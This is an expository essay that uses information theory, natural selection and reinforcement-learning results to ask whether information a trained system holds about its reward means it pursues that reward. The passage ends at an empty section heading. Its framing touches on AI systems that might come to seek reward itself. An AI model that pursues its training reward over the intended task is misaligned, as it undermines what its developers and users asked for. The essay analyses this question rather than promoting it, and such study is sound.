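# Whether Information Absorbed About an Objective Means a System Pursues It

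## The question and the terms it needs

Natural selection keeps organisms that leave descendants, and machine-learning procedures keep changes to a program that raise its score. Both processes leave traces of their criterion in what they produce, so studying an organism or program can often reveal what it took to survive or score well. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, provides units for measuring these traces. Whether the traces also show what the organism or program pursues is a separate question. AI safety researchers have debated it for some years because they want to know whether a system that learns from rewards will come to pursue rewards.

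An engineer trains a program that moves through a maze with a single fork. She runs it a few hundred times, giving each left turn a reward of 1 and each right turn a reward of 0. After each batch of runs, a training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves, to make the higher-reward turns more likely. The program turns left half the time at first and every time by the end of training. A colleague who never saw the reward rule can now inspect the parameters and correctly guess that left turns earned the reward. Does the program want the reward?

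An answer has to keep three claims apart:

- **Change:** the training signal altered the program.
- **Information:** the program carries information about the objective.
- **Pursuit:** the program pursues the objective.

The *training signal* is whatever determines which variants or parameter changes survive. For organisms it is fitness, and for programs it is a score or a measure of error. The *objective* is the criterion that this signal measures, such as reproductive success or, in the maze, the rule that rewards left turns. The maze example clearly shows change and information, since the parameters changed and the colleague guessed right. It leaves open whether the program pursues the objective, because a program with a fixed habit of turning left would produce exactly the same runs as one that works out where the reward is and heads there.

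### Policies, rewards and stages of training

The engineer's method is *reinforcement learning*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* describes it as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This wording leaves it unclear whether the training procedure or the trained program does the maximizing. Turner (2022) quotes the sentence in *Reward is not the optimization target* to dispute the idea that trained programs generally maximize reward.

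A *policy* is a rule that maps situations to actions, nowadays usually a trained neural network. The *reward* is the number that a reward function assigns to a state or an action. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) uses the simplest version of both. A policy is a list with one action for each state, and the reward function gives each state a number between 0 and 1. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies. The maze has one fork with two possible turns, so it has two policies.

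Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a loop. The model acts through a number of episodes, and a reward function then scores the recorded actions. Gradient descent, which shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, makes the better actions more likely, and the next batch begins. The model never receives the reward as an input. Ringer compares the process to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. A designer can build a system that reads its own reward, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, but the common procedures don't do this. The maze program could therefore go through its whole training without any internal state that registers a score.

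Ringer concludes that no learned goal will be "get more reward". The mechanics of training don't support a conclusion that strong, because a program can pick up information about a score from somewhere other than the score itself. For language models, an obvious source is *pretraining*, the long opening stage in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. *Fine-tuning* is the shorter training that follows, on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, and it adjusts the same parameters for particular uses. A language model has therefore absorbed a great deal of human writing about rewards, tests and examiners before it receives its first reward. Turner remarked in 2022 that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

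### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

A coin is enough to define all three measures. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave the *entropy* of an uncertain outcome as

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability 1/2 each, and its entropy is 1 bit. A coin with two heads has entropy 0, because nobody is in doubt about it. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes out at about 0.47 bits. For a given number of outcomes the entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number, so eight equally likely outcomes make 3 bits.

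*Mutual information* is the amount of uncertainty about one thing that knowledge of another removes, averaged over the possible cases:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The last term is the entropy that remains in X for someone who knows Y. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin in the next room and calls out the result. If the friend is honest, the call removes the full bit of uncertainty about the coin. If the friend calls heads or tails at random, it removes none. If the friend misreports one toss in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after each call, which leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information between coin and call. Mutual information is never negative, and it is symmetrical, meaning the coin and the call provide the same amount of information about each other.

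*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q, over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. A coin that always lands heads has a divergence of 1 bit from a fair coin, and the bent coin has a divergence of 0.53 bits. The order matters, since taking the fair coin as P and the bent coin as Q gives 0.74 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between what an observer believes about X after learning Y and what the observer believed before.

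For the maze, KL divergence is a natural measure of how training changed the program. The program turned left or right with equal probability before training and always turned left afterward, a divergence of 1 bit at the fork. These two versions of the program are enough to compute the divergence, but measuring information requires something more.

### Bits about an objective need rival objectives

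Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem and focused on the fact that the actual message is "one selected from a set of possible messages". Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source with only two possible messages therefore has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long and intricate the messages are. The limit is the same even if each message is a whole novel.

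So the number of bits that the maze program carries about its reward depends on what else the engineer might have rewarded. If she tossed a fair coin to decide which turn to reward, the program carries 1 bit. If she would have rewarded left turns regardless, it carries none, and someone who knew this would learn nothing about the rule from the program, even though training changed it just as much. A program can also carry information about its reward when training hasn't changed it. Suppose that half of all untrained programs always turn left and half always turn right, and that the engineer checks which way hers turns and then rewards that turn. Training changes nothing, but the finished program still carries 1 bit about the reward.

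| How the engineer picks the turn to reward | Program before training | Change at the fork (KL divergence) | Information about the reward (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Even odds | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| By a fair coin | Even odds | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whichever way the program already turns | Always left or always right, equally often | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If there were eight arms and one were drawn at random, the information would rise to 3 bits, but the finished program could still be only a habit of walking into one arm.

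Anyone who reports such a number has therefore chosen a set of alternatives and given each a probability. Harwood and colleagues state their choice explicitly. They ask how much one learns about the environment, rather than the reward, from being told which policy is best in it. Starting from a uniform distribution over all possible environments with n states and m actions per state, they find that the answer is exactly n log₂ m bits, or 3 bits for three states with two actions each. The result also holds for other starting distributions that treat the actions alike. A distribution that made some policies more likely to be best than others would give fewer bits.

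The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov wanted a measure without this dependence. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then halts, and it refers to that object alone. As Grünwald and Vitányi report, he thought the probabilistic definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to the information in a novel. A single network with its own training history seems more like the novel. However, no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so it is awkward to apply to a network with billions of parameters.

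### Representing and pursuing

A system can carry information about an objective without using it as information about that objective. To *represent* something, a system must have an internal state that stands for the thing, and the rest of the system must use that state as standing for it. A maze program meets this condition if it stores the reward's location and its steering component consults that location, but not if its only trace of the reward is a strong bias toward the left. The amount of information alone does not distinguish the two programs, and Harwood and colleagues make claims only about how much information an internal model of the world must contain, not about the form it must take.

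To *pursue* an outcome is to choose actions because one expects them to bring it about, so the choice changes when the expectation changes. Suppose the engineer moves the reward to the right-hand arm, posts a notice of the move at the entrance, and does no further training. A program that pursues the reward and can read the notice will turn right, while one that turns left out of habit will still turn left. If the program can't read the notice, the test doesn't distinguish pursuit from habit, because the program's expectation hasn't changed.

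*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The goal came from the prompt, not from a reward for solving mazes. The model chose worse steps on larger and more cluttered grids. But when the researchers reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the starting square with the goal, its performance did not differ significantly on any of their measures. Its steps followed the goal to its new place, as the definition of pursuit requires.

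In another test, the researchers put a key on the grid with no door for it to open. The model picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps led toward the key. These steps alone do not settle whether the model pursues keys to some degree. Failure is also ambiguous, because a model that misses the goal may be pursuing it but lack the ability to reach it. The researchers therefore also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a feature from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's steps were broadly consistent with it. A probe shows only that the information is present. The agreement between the map and the steps is some evidence that the model uses the map, though altering the map and watching the steps would be a more direct test.

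Arghal and colleagues say that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems. Some philosophers doubt that an objective method is possible. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine the proposal that a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its left and right turns. If there is no cheese, all routes are equally good, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as possible. If there is cheese, the mouse may be after this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and its turns may fit all three. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits the system.

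The working definition of pursuit also has this difficulty, but makes it easier to handle. Like a count of bits, a finding of pursuit is relative to alternatives. Moving the reward to the right-hand arm shows whether a program pursues the reward or the left-hand arm. If some object always lies beside the reward, the engineer would have to move the two separately to tell which one the program pursues. Turner's term *reward optimizer* requires a similar separation, since it covers only agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward.

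### Two inferences

A system that pursues an objective flexibly needs information about it. This makes it somewhat plausible that a system pursues an objective if training has given it a lot of information about that objective, but the conclusion does not follow. The eight-armed maze already casts doubt on it, since the 3 bits about the reward there may be held in nothing more than a habit.

Rewards pass only a few bits into a network, but this doesn't show that they can't have made it pursue something as intricate as an objective. One bit is enough to pick between two messages of any length, and it might also be enough to pick between two objectives that a network can already follow after pretraining.

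## What natural selection records about fitness, and what organisms pursue

A standard equation describes how natural selection changes a population in one generation, so we can count the bits exactly. Suppose that a fifth of the aphids on a plant are green and the rest are pink. They reproduce without sex, and daughters have their mother's colour. Each green aphid leaves three surviving daughters and each pink aphid leaves two. In this simple model, the number of surviving daughters is the aphid's *fitness*. Every five aphids leave 3 green and 8 pink daughters, so the green share rises from 20% to about 27%.

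In general, if type i has frequency p_i and fitness w_i, its frequency in the next generation is

q_i = p_i w_i / w̄,

where w̄ is the average fitness, here 2.2. Selection reweights each type by its fitness, and dividing by the average makes the new frequencies sum to 1.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, has the same form. Let p_i be the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, w_i the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and w̄ the overall probability of the evidence. Then q_i is the revised probability. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 20% chance that a suspect is guilty, then finds a clue that is one and a half times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent. The detective should also move to 27%.

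In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, the biologist Frank (2012) thinks this analogy has so far provided "little more than a match of labels". Unlike the detective's hypotheses, which are about a crime, green and pink aphids are not about anything. The equation must also be applied carefully to organisms that reproduce sexually, because sex breaks up the combinations of genes that the equation treats as types.

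### The size of the change

The KL divergence of the new frequencies from the old ones, D(q‖p), measures how much one generation of selection changes the population. For the aphids it is 0.015 nats, or 0.022 bits. The divergence is zero if all types are equally fit. When the differences in fitness are small, it is approximately half the variance in the logarithm of fitness. That approximation gives 0.013 nats for the aphids, which is fairly close given that a 50% advantage is not small. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post that collects such results, connects the formula to Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of 1930, in which the variance in fitness sets the rate at which selection raises average fitness.

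In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked what it costs to carry a favoured *allele*, or variant of a gene, all the way to *fixation*, where every member of the population has it. Suppose that carriers have fitness 1 + s and others have fitness 1, with s small. While the allele is at frequency p, average fitness falls short of the best possible by about s(1 − p). Selection meanwhile raises the frequency by about sp(1 − p) per generation. Dividing the shortfall by the speed gives the cost of each small step in frequency, 1/p, and adding up these steps from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives a total of

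−ln p₀.

The advantage s cancels out because strong selection requires more nats per generation but takes fewer generations. An allele that starts at 1% requires 4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits, and one that starts at 50% requires 1 bit. Fruit of Preterition notes that sexual reproduction and dominance (the masking of one allele by another) add correction factors.

Haldane's total is also the KL divergence between the final population and the initial one. The divergences between successive generations add up to far less. If the allele has a 1% advantage and starts at a frequency of 1%, they sum to only about 0.005 nats, while the total is 4.61 nats. This is because divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so dividing a large change into many small steps makes the sum small. A figure in bits per generation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it compares each generation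 with the previous one or with some fixed reference.

### Change without information about the environment

None of these formulas includes the environment. Suppose an allele at 1% frequency has no effect on fitness. Some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, and the resulting random change in allele frequencies, called *genetic drift*, usually eliminates the allele. About one time in a hundred, drift carries it to fixation instead. The population has then changed by 6.64 bits, the same amount as if selection had fixed the allele. But this outcome was equally likely in any environment, so it provides no information about the environment.

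Suppose that two alleles start at 50% each, that the climate is equally likely to be wet or dry, and that selection fixes one allele in a wet climate and the other in a dry one. The population changes by 1 bit, and anyone who sees which allele won also learns 1 bit about the climate. If the climate was certain to be wet, the population still changes by 1 bit, but seeing which allele won provides no information about the climate.

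One identity covers all of this. Let P(e) be the probability of environment e, q_e the composition that the population ends up with in that environment, and q̄ the average of these compositions over all the environments. Let E be the environment and T the type of an individual drawn at random from the final population. Then

Σ P(e) D(q_e‖p) = I(E; T) + D(q̄‖p).

The average divergence equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the average outcome from the start. This follows from writing the ratio q_e/p as (q_e/q̄) × (q̄/p). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives the two terms.

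| Case | Average divergence | Information about the environment | Divergence of the average outcome from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allele at 1%, fixed by drift | 6.64 bits | 0 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Two alleles at 50%, environment equally likely to favour either | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two alleles at 50%, environment always favours the same one | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The row for drift covers only the histories in which the allele spreads to the whole population. If we also count the 99% of histories in which it disappears, its expected frequency is still 1% in every environment, and all three entries drop to zero.

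*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), a decision theory paper, states the identity under its usual name, the "golden formula", and uses it to show that mutual information is the smallest average divergence that any common reference can give. So the information can't exceed the average change if a population would start from the same composition in every environment. The maze program that was rewarded for its existing habit didn't meet this condition, and neither would a species that settles wherever its existing types do well.

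The probabilities in the identity can be frequencies in a real population. Bucci's *On Information in Evolutionary Processes* uses the example of the peppered moth, whose dark and pale forms do well in different surroundings. Suppose both forms are equally common everywhere at first, and selection then leaves only dark moths in sooty woods and only pale moths in an equal number of clean ones. The species as a whole would still be half dark and half pale, but the population in each wood would have changed by 1 bit, and a moth's colour would now provide 1 bit of information about where it lives. Bucci uses KL divergence to measure how strongly a population has been reshaped and mutual information to measure how far it has adapted. To measure adaptation this way, a researcher must decide beforehand which types and which features of the environment to compare, since choosing them afterward to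 fit the outcome could inflate the number.

### How fast selection can accumulate information

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik prove a limit on how many bits selection can add to a population per generation in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They imagine running a population's evolution many times with selection and many times without it, and measure information as the KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes. Drift alone counts as zero because it operates in both sets of runs. If selection determines which of the four DNA letters occupies each of n sites and leaves the other sites to chance, it contributes 2n bits.

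The limit is

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩,

where ΔD is the information gained in a generation and N is the size of the population. C is the divergence between the parents that selection picks and the parents that chance alone would pick, which is the aphids' D(q‖p) measured in bits. The angle brackets denote an average over the states that the population might be in. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents. The proof covers the Wright–Fisher and Moran models, in which a finite population replaces its members by random draws from the parents, either all at once or one at a time, as well as a continuous approximation to them.

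This limit can be high. With an effective population of 10,000, sexual reproduction and a cost C of 0.03 bits, it allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could specify a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some of the selection was probably strong, and therefore inefficient, and some may have reversed earlier gains. For a single new beneficial allele, very weak selection can yield up to N bits per unit of cost, while selection so strong that only carriers reproduce yields one bit per unit. Much of the cost of strong selection comes from making the allele spread faster, which doesn't change the final outcome.

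Weak selection also spreads information thinly across the genome. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 genetic sites that contributed equally to a single trait. Selection biased each site by less than a tenth of a bit, barely distinguishable from chance, yet the trait as a whole carried 88 bits, none of which could be traced to a specific part of the genome.

The figure of 88 bits compares selection with no selection in one fixed environment, so it includes bits that would be there even if the environment were certain in advance, like the bit in the climate that was always going to be wet. The limit is still useful because of the golden formula. If the population's starting point and its behaviour without selection are the same in every possible environment, its information about which environment it evolved in can't exceed the average of this measure across those environments.

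An earlier and much lower limit circulated among people interested in AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most 1 bit per generation. He reasoned that if half of all children fail to reproduce, selection has halved the possibilities once, which is 1 bit. He combined this limit with the rate of copying errors to calculate that at most 25 megabytes of the human genome could be meaningful.

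Yudkowsky then added a warning that his simulation of a sexually reproducing population didn't produce the expected result. When Wei Dai rewrote the program, the information the population could sustain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but still thought that roughly one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution. Hledík and colleagues trace the older, stricter limits of this type to models that leave out chance. Their formula for maintaining information under weak selection approaches an inverse square when mutations are frequent for the size of the population, which is consistent with Dai's result.

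### Frank's reading of the Price equation

Frank makes a broader claim, that the standard equations of selection have been equations about information all along. He starts from the Price equation, named after George Price, which divides the change in the average of any trait z into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i − p_i) z_i + Σ q_i Δz_i.

The first part comes from changes in how common the types are, and the second from differences between parents and their offspring. Frank attributes the first part to selection and takes the logarithm of fitness as the trait. The reweighting equation gives ln w_i = ln w̄ + ln(q_i/p_i). Substituting this into the first part yields

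Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i/p_i) = D(q‖p) + D(p‖q).

The right-hand side is the *Jeffreys divergence*, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. So the increase in average log fitness due to selection equals a standard quantity from information theory, which Frank interprets as information the population has acquired about its environment.

The philosopher of biology Sarkar (2014), in *Does "Information" Provide a Compelling Framework for a Theory of Natural Selection?*, objects that the equality holds only if average fitness is constant, which would mean there is no selection. Crawford (2015), in *Sarkar on Frank*, replies that Sarkar's main argument rests on a mathematical error. Frank's equality does hold when average fitness changes. The term ln w̄ is the same for every type, and the changes in frequency sum to zero, so the term drops out. The aphids' average fitness rises from 2.2 to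 2.27, but the increase in their average log fitness still equals the Jeffreys divergence, at 0.029 nats.

A correct equation may still not measure information about the environment. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) calls the Price equation purely descriptive because it defines each type's relative fitness as its new frequency divided by its old one. By that definition, an allele that became more common by luck was fitter, and its rise adds to the Jeffreys divergence just as an adaptation's would. Frank (2012) also acknowledges that a universal measure of this sort leaves out what the information is about, and has to use the organisms' traits to give the information meaning.

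Evolutionary psychologists have their own reason not to define fitness by results. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that natural selection occurs only when some individuals have more offspring than others because of how they are designed, so an organism's fitness is not simply the number of offspring it happens to have. On this view, calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about why it spread in the past, but leaves open what the organisms that now have it are trying to do.

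### Adaptation-executers

The human preference for sweet food is an example of information that selection has stored about an environment. For most of human history calories were scarce and sweetness was a sign of them, so people who liked sweet food presumably left more descendants. A biologist who knew only about human taste could infer something about the ancestral diet. Does someone who eats a bar of chocolate therefore pursue reproductive success?

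Tooby and Cosmides (1995) write in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers," a line that has become a slogan. They reason that selection can't adjust an individual's behaviour to suit a particular situation. It can only make some inherited mechanisms more common than others, based on how those mechanisms performed in the past, and the mechanisms keep operating whether or not they still help.

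The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* argues that if human taste were aimed at maximizing fitness, as the rival view holds, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, which they don't. Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in the online collection Read the Sequences, describes taste as fitted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but now operating in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising. This resembles moving the reward to the other arm of the maze, because sweetness and reproductive success are less closely linked than they used to be.

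The test is imperfect, though, because a person might pursue fitness without knowing that chocolate is bad for it. Contraception removes much of this doubt, because couples who use it expect that sex will not lead to a child and have sex anyway, often for that reason. If they wanted sex only as a way to have children, they should stop wanting it when they don't expect a child. Some couples who delay or space their children may end up with more surviving grandchildren, but that doesn't explain those who use contraception all their lives because they want no children.

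People in these examples still pursue things flexibly, rather than acting only on reflex. Someone who craves chocolate will walk to a different shop if they hear that the nearest one is closed, and will stay at home if they hear that all the shops are. By the working definition, that person pursues chocolate, or its taste. Here selection produced a flexible pursuit of something that used to accompany fitness.

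Executing instructions doesn't rule out pursuing a goal. A chess computer pursues a win by executing instructions, and organisms might likewise maximize fitness by executing adaptations, so one objection is that the contrast between executing and maximizing confuses two levels of description. But the computer's moves change when different moves would lead to a win, whereas the taste for sugar persists when sugar no longer helps. Whether a mechanism pursues fitness depends on what its output tracks, and most adaptations seem to track something more immediate than fitness.

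The things organisms pursue vary a great deal in how closely they are tied to fitness, and this is the best reply to a sweeping version of the slogan. Many animals and people pursue things that are closely tied to it. A mother who can't find her child searches, asks strangers, and changes direction as soon as someone reports a sighting. Many couples who have trouble conceiving go through years of medical treatment. People also pursue status ingeniously, and they change how they seek it when their community begins to admire different things. In ancestral conditions, status probably helped people find mates and feed their children. A biologist who predicted behaviour by assuming that people wanted descendants would often be right.

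The predictions fail when raising young or gaining status no longer coincides with reproducing. Reed warblers feed the cuckoo chick in their nest after it has pushed out their own eggs. Parents who adopt an unrelated child often care for it as devotedly as they would for any other, and few men are eager to donate sperm, although it could give them dozens of genetic children with little effort. Ambitious people may put off having a family until it is too late, or join a religious order that forbids it. In each case the behaviour follows something that usually correlates with reproduction rather than reproduction itself. While the two coincided, an observer would have found it hard to tell which one the organism was pursuing, just as several different motives can earn a trained model the same reward.

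Selection had little opportunity to produce a direct desire for fitness. An organism's number of descendants becomes apparent only over generations, too late to guide its choice of food, whereas it can taste sweetness at the first bite. For most of evolutionary history, no organism had the concept of fitness either. Evolutionary biologists can now define and measure reproductive success and explain how to increase it, but they don't appear to have unusually large families.

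## How much reinforcement learning stores about its reward

The simplest way to select for reward is to choose among a model's outputs without changing the model. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers to the same request, a reward function scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose a model writes 1,024 limericks and a judge keeps the funniest. Someone who reads all of them and hears which one won learns at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits about the judge's taste, and learns the full 10 bits only if they had thought every limerick equally likely to win.

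Selection also changes the distribution of limericks that reach the public, and KL divergence measures this change. Give each limerick a number u, the share of the model's limericks that it beats. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of n drafts has the probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. Their average value of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence comes to

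ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For 1,024 drafts this is 5.9 nats, or about 8.6 bits.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers often treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 earns more reward. Choosing the best of any number of drafts moves the output distribution at most 1 bit from the original, but the formula grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. The formula is nearly exact when every possible answer is improbable, which is usually true of long texts. For example, if no limerick has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is at most 0.002 nats too high for 1,024 drafts.

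The golden formula applies here as it did to natural selection, because the model starts from the same distribution whoever the judge is. Someone who sees only the winning limerick, and not the 1,023 losers, therefore learns at most 8.6 bits about the judge's taste. The selection is still strong, since Beirami and colleagues show that the winner of n drafts can beat a fresh draft with a probability of up to n/(n + 1), or 99.9% for 1,024 drafts.

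This procedure produces nothing that represents the reward. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the winning text is just a limerick. Some developers go on to train the model on the winning texts, as Meta did with its Llama 2 models, and the selection then affects the parameters too.

### A ceiling on what rewards can add

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function affects the parameters only through the scores it assigns. Let R be the reward function, r₁ to r_T the rewards from T episodes, and W the final parameters. Suppose that the starting parameters, the tasks and the random numbers in the training procedure have nothing to do with R. Someone who had all of these and the list of rewards could rerun the training and arrive at the same W. The parameters therefore can't carry more information about R than the list does, and the list can't carry more than its own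 entropy:

I(R; W) ≤ H(r₁, …, r_T) ≤ H(r₁) + … + H(r_T).

This holds for a network of any size and any update rule, including the usual one, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

If an episode can only pass or fail, the entropy of its reward, H(p), depends only on the pass rate p. It is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. It is also 0.08 bits at 99%, because the outcome is just as predictable. A million episodes can therefore add at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, at a 50% pass rate, and about 10 kilobytes at 1%.

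Training often provides far less information than this limit allows. The maze program made a few hundred runs, which would allow a few hundred bits, but there was only 1 bit to learn, because anyone who knows the first turn and its reward can work out the rewards for all the later turns.

The training method may also discard information. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model attempts each task several times, and the update reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts pass or all of them fail, none is above average and the rewards don't change the parameters. According to *Knapsack RL* (2025), a group of N attempts, each with probability p of passing, produces an update with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight attempts per task, this is over 99% at a pass rate of 50%, but only 8% at a pass rate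 of 1%.

Repeated attempts at one problem also provide overlapping information. Suppose a maths problem has one correct answer and the model makes 32 attempts at it. The scores can show only which of the proposed answers is correct, or that none is. There are at most 33 possibilities, so the scores together provide at most about 5 bits about the answer key, rather than 32.

A designer can raise the ceiling by giving partial credit or scoring each step. The ceiling fails if information about the reward reaches the parameters by another route. For example, an engineer might choose the starting network with the reward in mind, the prompts might describe how the grading works, or a language model might pick up the information in pretraining. In such cases, the summed entropy limits only the information that the rewards add.

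### Bits per token and bits per attempt

Pretraining can provide much more information because it corrects the model at every *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Toby Ord estimates the difference in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn, and Ord thinks the figure is about 3 for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

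For reinforcement learning, he assumes a pass/fail reward and episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, based on published figures for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. This gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For the longest tasks that models could then complete about half the time, he guesses an episode takes a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

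Ord points out that these are upper limits, and that a model may absorb much less than the training makes available. He also notes that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely does.

Long episodes account for only part of the gap. Suppose every answer is a single token and the model gives the correct one with probability p. Supervised learning shows the model the correct answer, which provides −log₂ p bits. Reinforcement learning shows the model only whether its own answer was correct, which provides H(p) bits on average.

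| Chance that the model answers correctly | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Average bits from a pass/fail score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

A network with random parameters would fail almost every time, and its failures would provide almost no information. Pretraining raises the pass rate enough to make rewards informative. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) supports this dependence on the starting model by showing theoretically that, when only final answers earn rewards, any method may in the worst case need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the pretrained model.

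*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines, uses the same reasoning to predict how few trained parameters would be enough for reinforcement learning. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes a network's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones, called an adapter. In one experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the rewards provided at most about 320,000 bits. Even the smallest standard adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, so the team expected it to have more than enough capacity, and it learned as well as the full network. The same count for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with 5.3 million episodes, gives 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte.

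One bit per attempt is a generous assumption. If each problem had a single correct answer, its 32 attempts would together provide about 5 bits, and the upper limit for the maths experiment would drop from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. The small adapter's success is consistent with either figure, but it doesn't show how much the adapter absorbed, because 3 million parameters could hold much more than 320,000 bits.

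### Thirteen parameters

A far smaller adapter gives a much tighter limit. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes (208 bits), in Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the model's accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 episodes. The rewards could have provided up to 90,000 bits, but the update could store at most 208 bits about them.

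The size of the improvement is less certain. When Morris and colleagues trained the model on harder problems, they compared it with a published baseline in which the untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K. Compared with that baseline, training 13 parameters added less than 4 percentage points on GSM8K, but it raised the average over six maths tests from 40% to 50%. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only mathematics.

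The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes (208 bits), too little to hold instructions for solving word problems. They work by adjusting the strength of fixed random combinations of patterns already in the pretrained parameters, so they would be useless without that particular model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing out longer solutions.

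Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters, despite providing many more bits. Morris and colleagues think this is because a written solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter. For example, a student who learns from a tutor's worked solutions may copy the tutor's habit of underlining everything twice along with the method. If the student hears only whether each attempt was right, they get much less information, but all of it concerns what makes an attempt right. Over many attempts, the features that affect the score add up and the rest average out.

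This would also explain how, despite the low estimates, reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a pretrained model within a few dozen updates, while the same number of pretraining updates achieves very little. If most of the bits in pretraining have nothing to do with a given task, a few bits about the task could easily help more. The explanation remains speculative, because a count of bits doesn't measure how relevant they are. It also implies that a small number of relevant bits can bring out something a model almost does already, but can't teach it a language from scratch.

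### Information about the training examples

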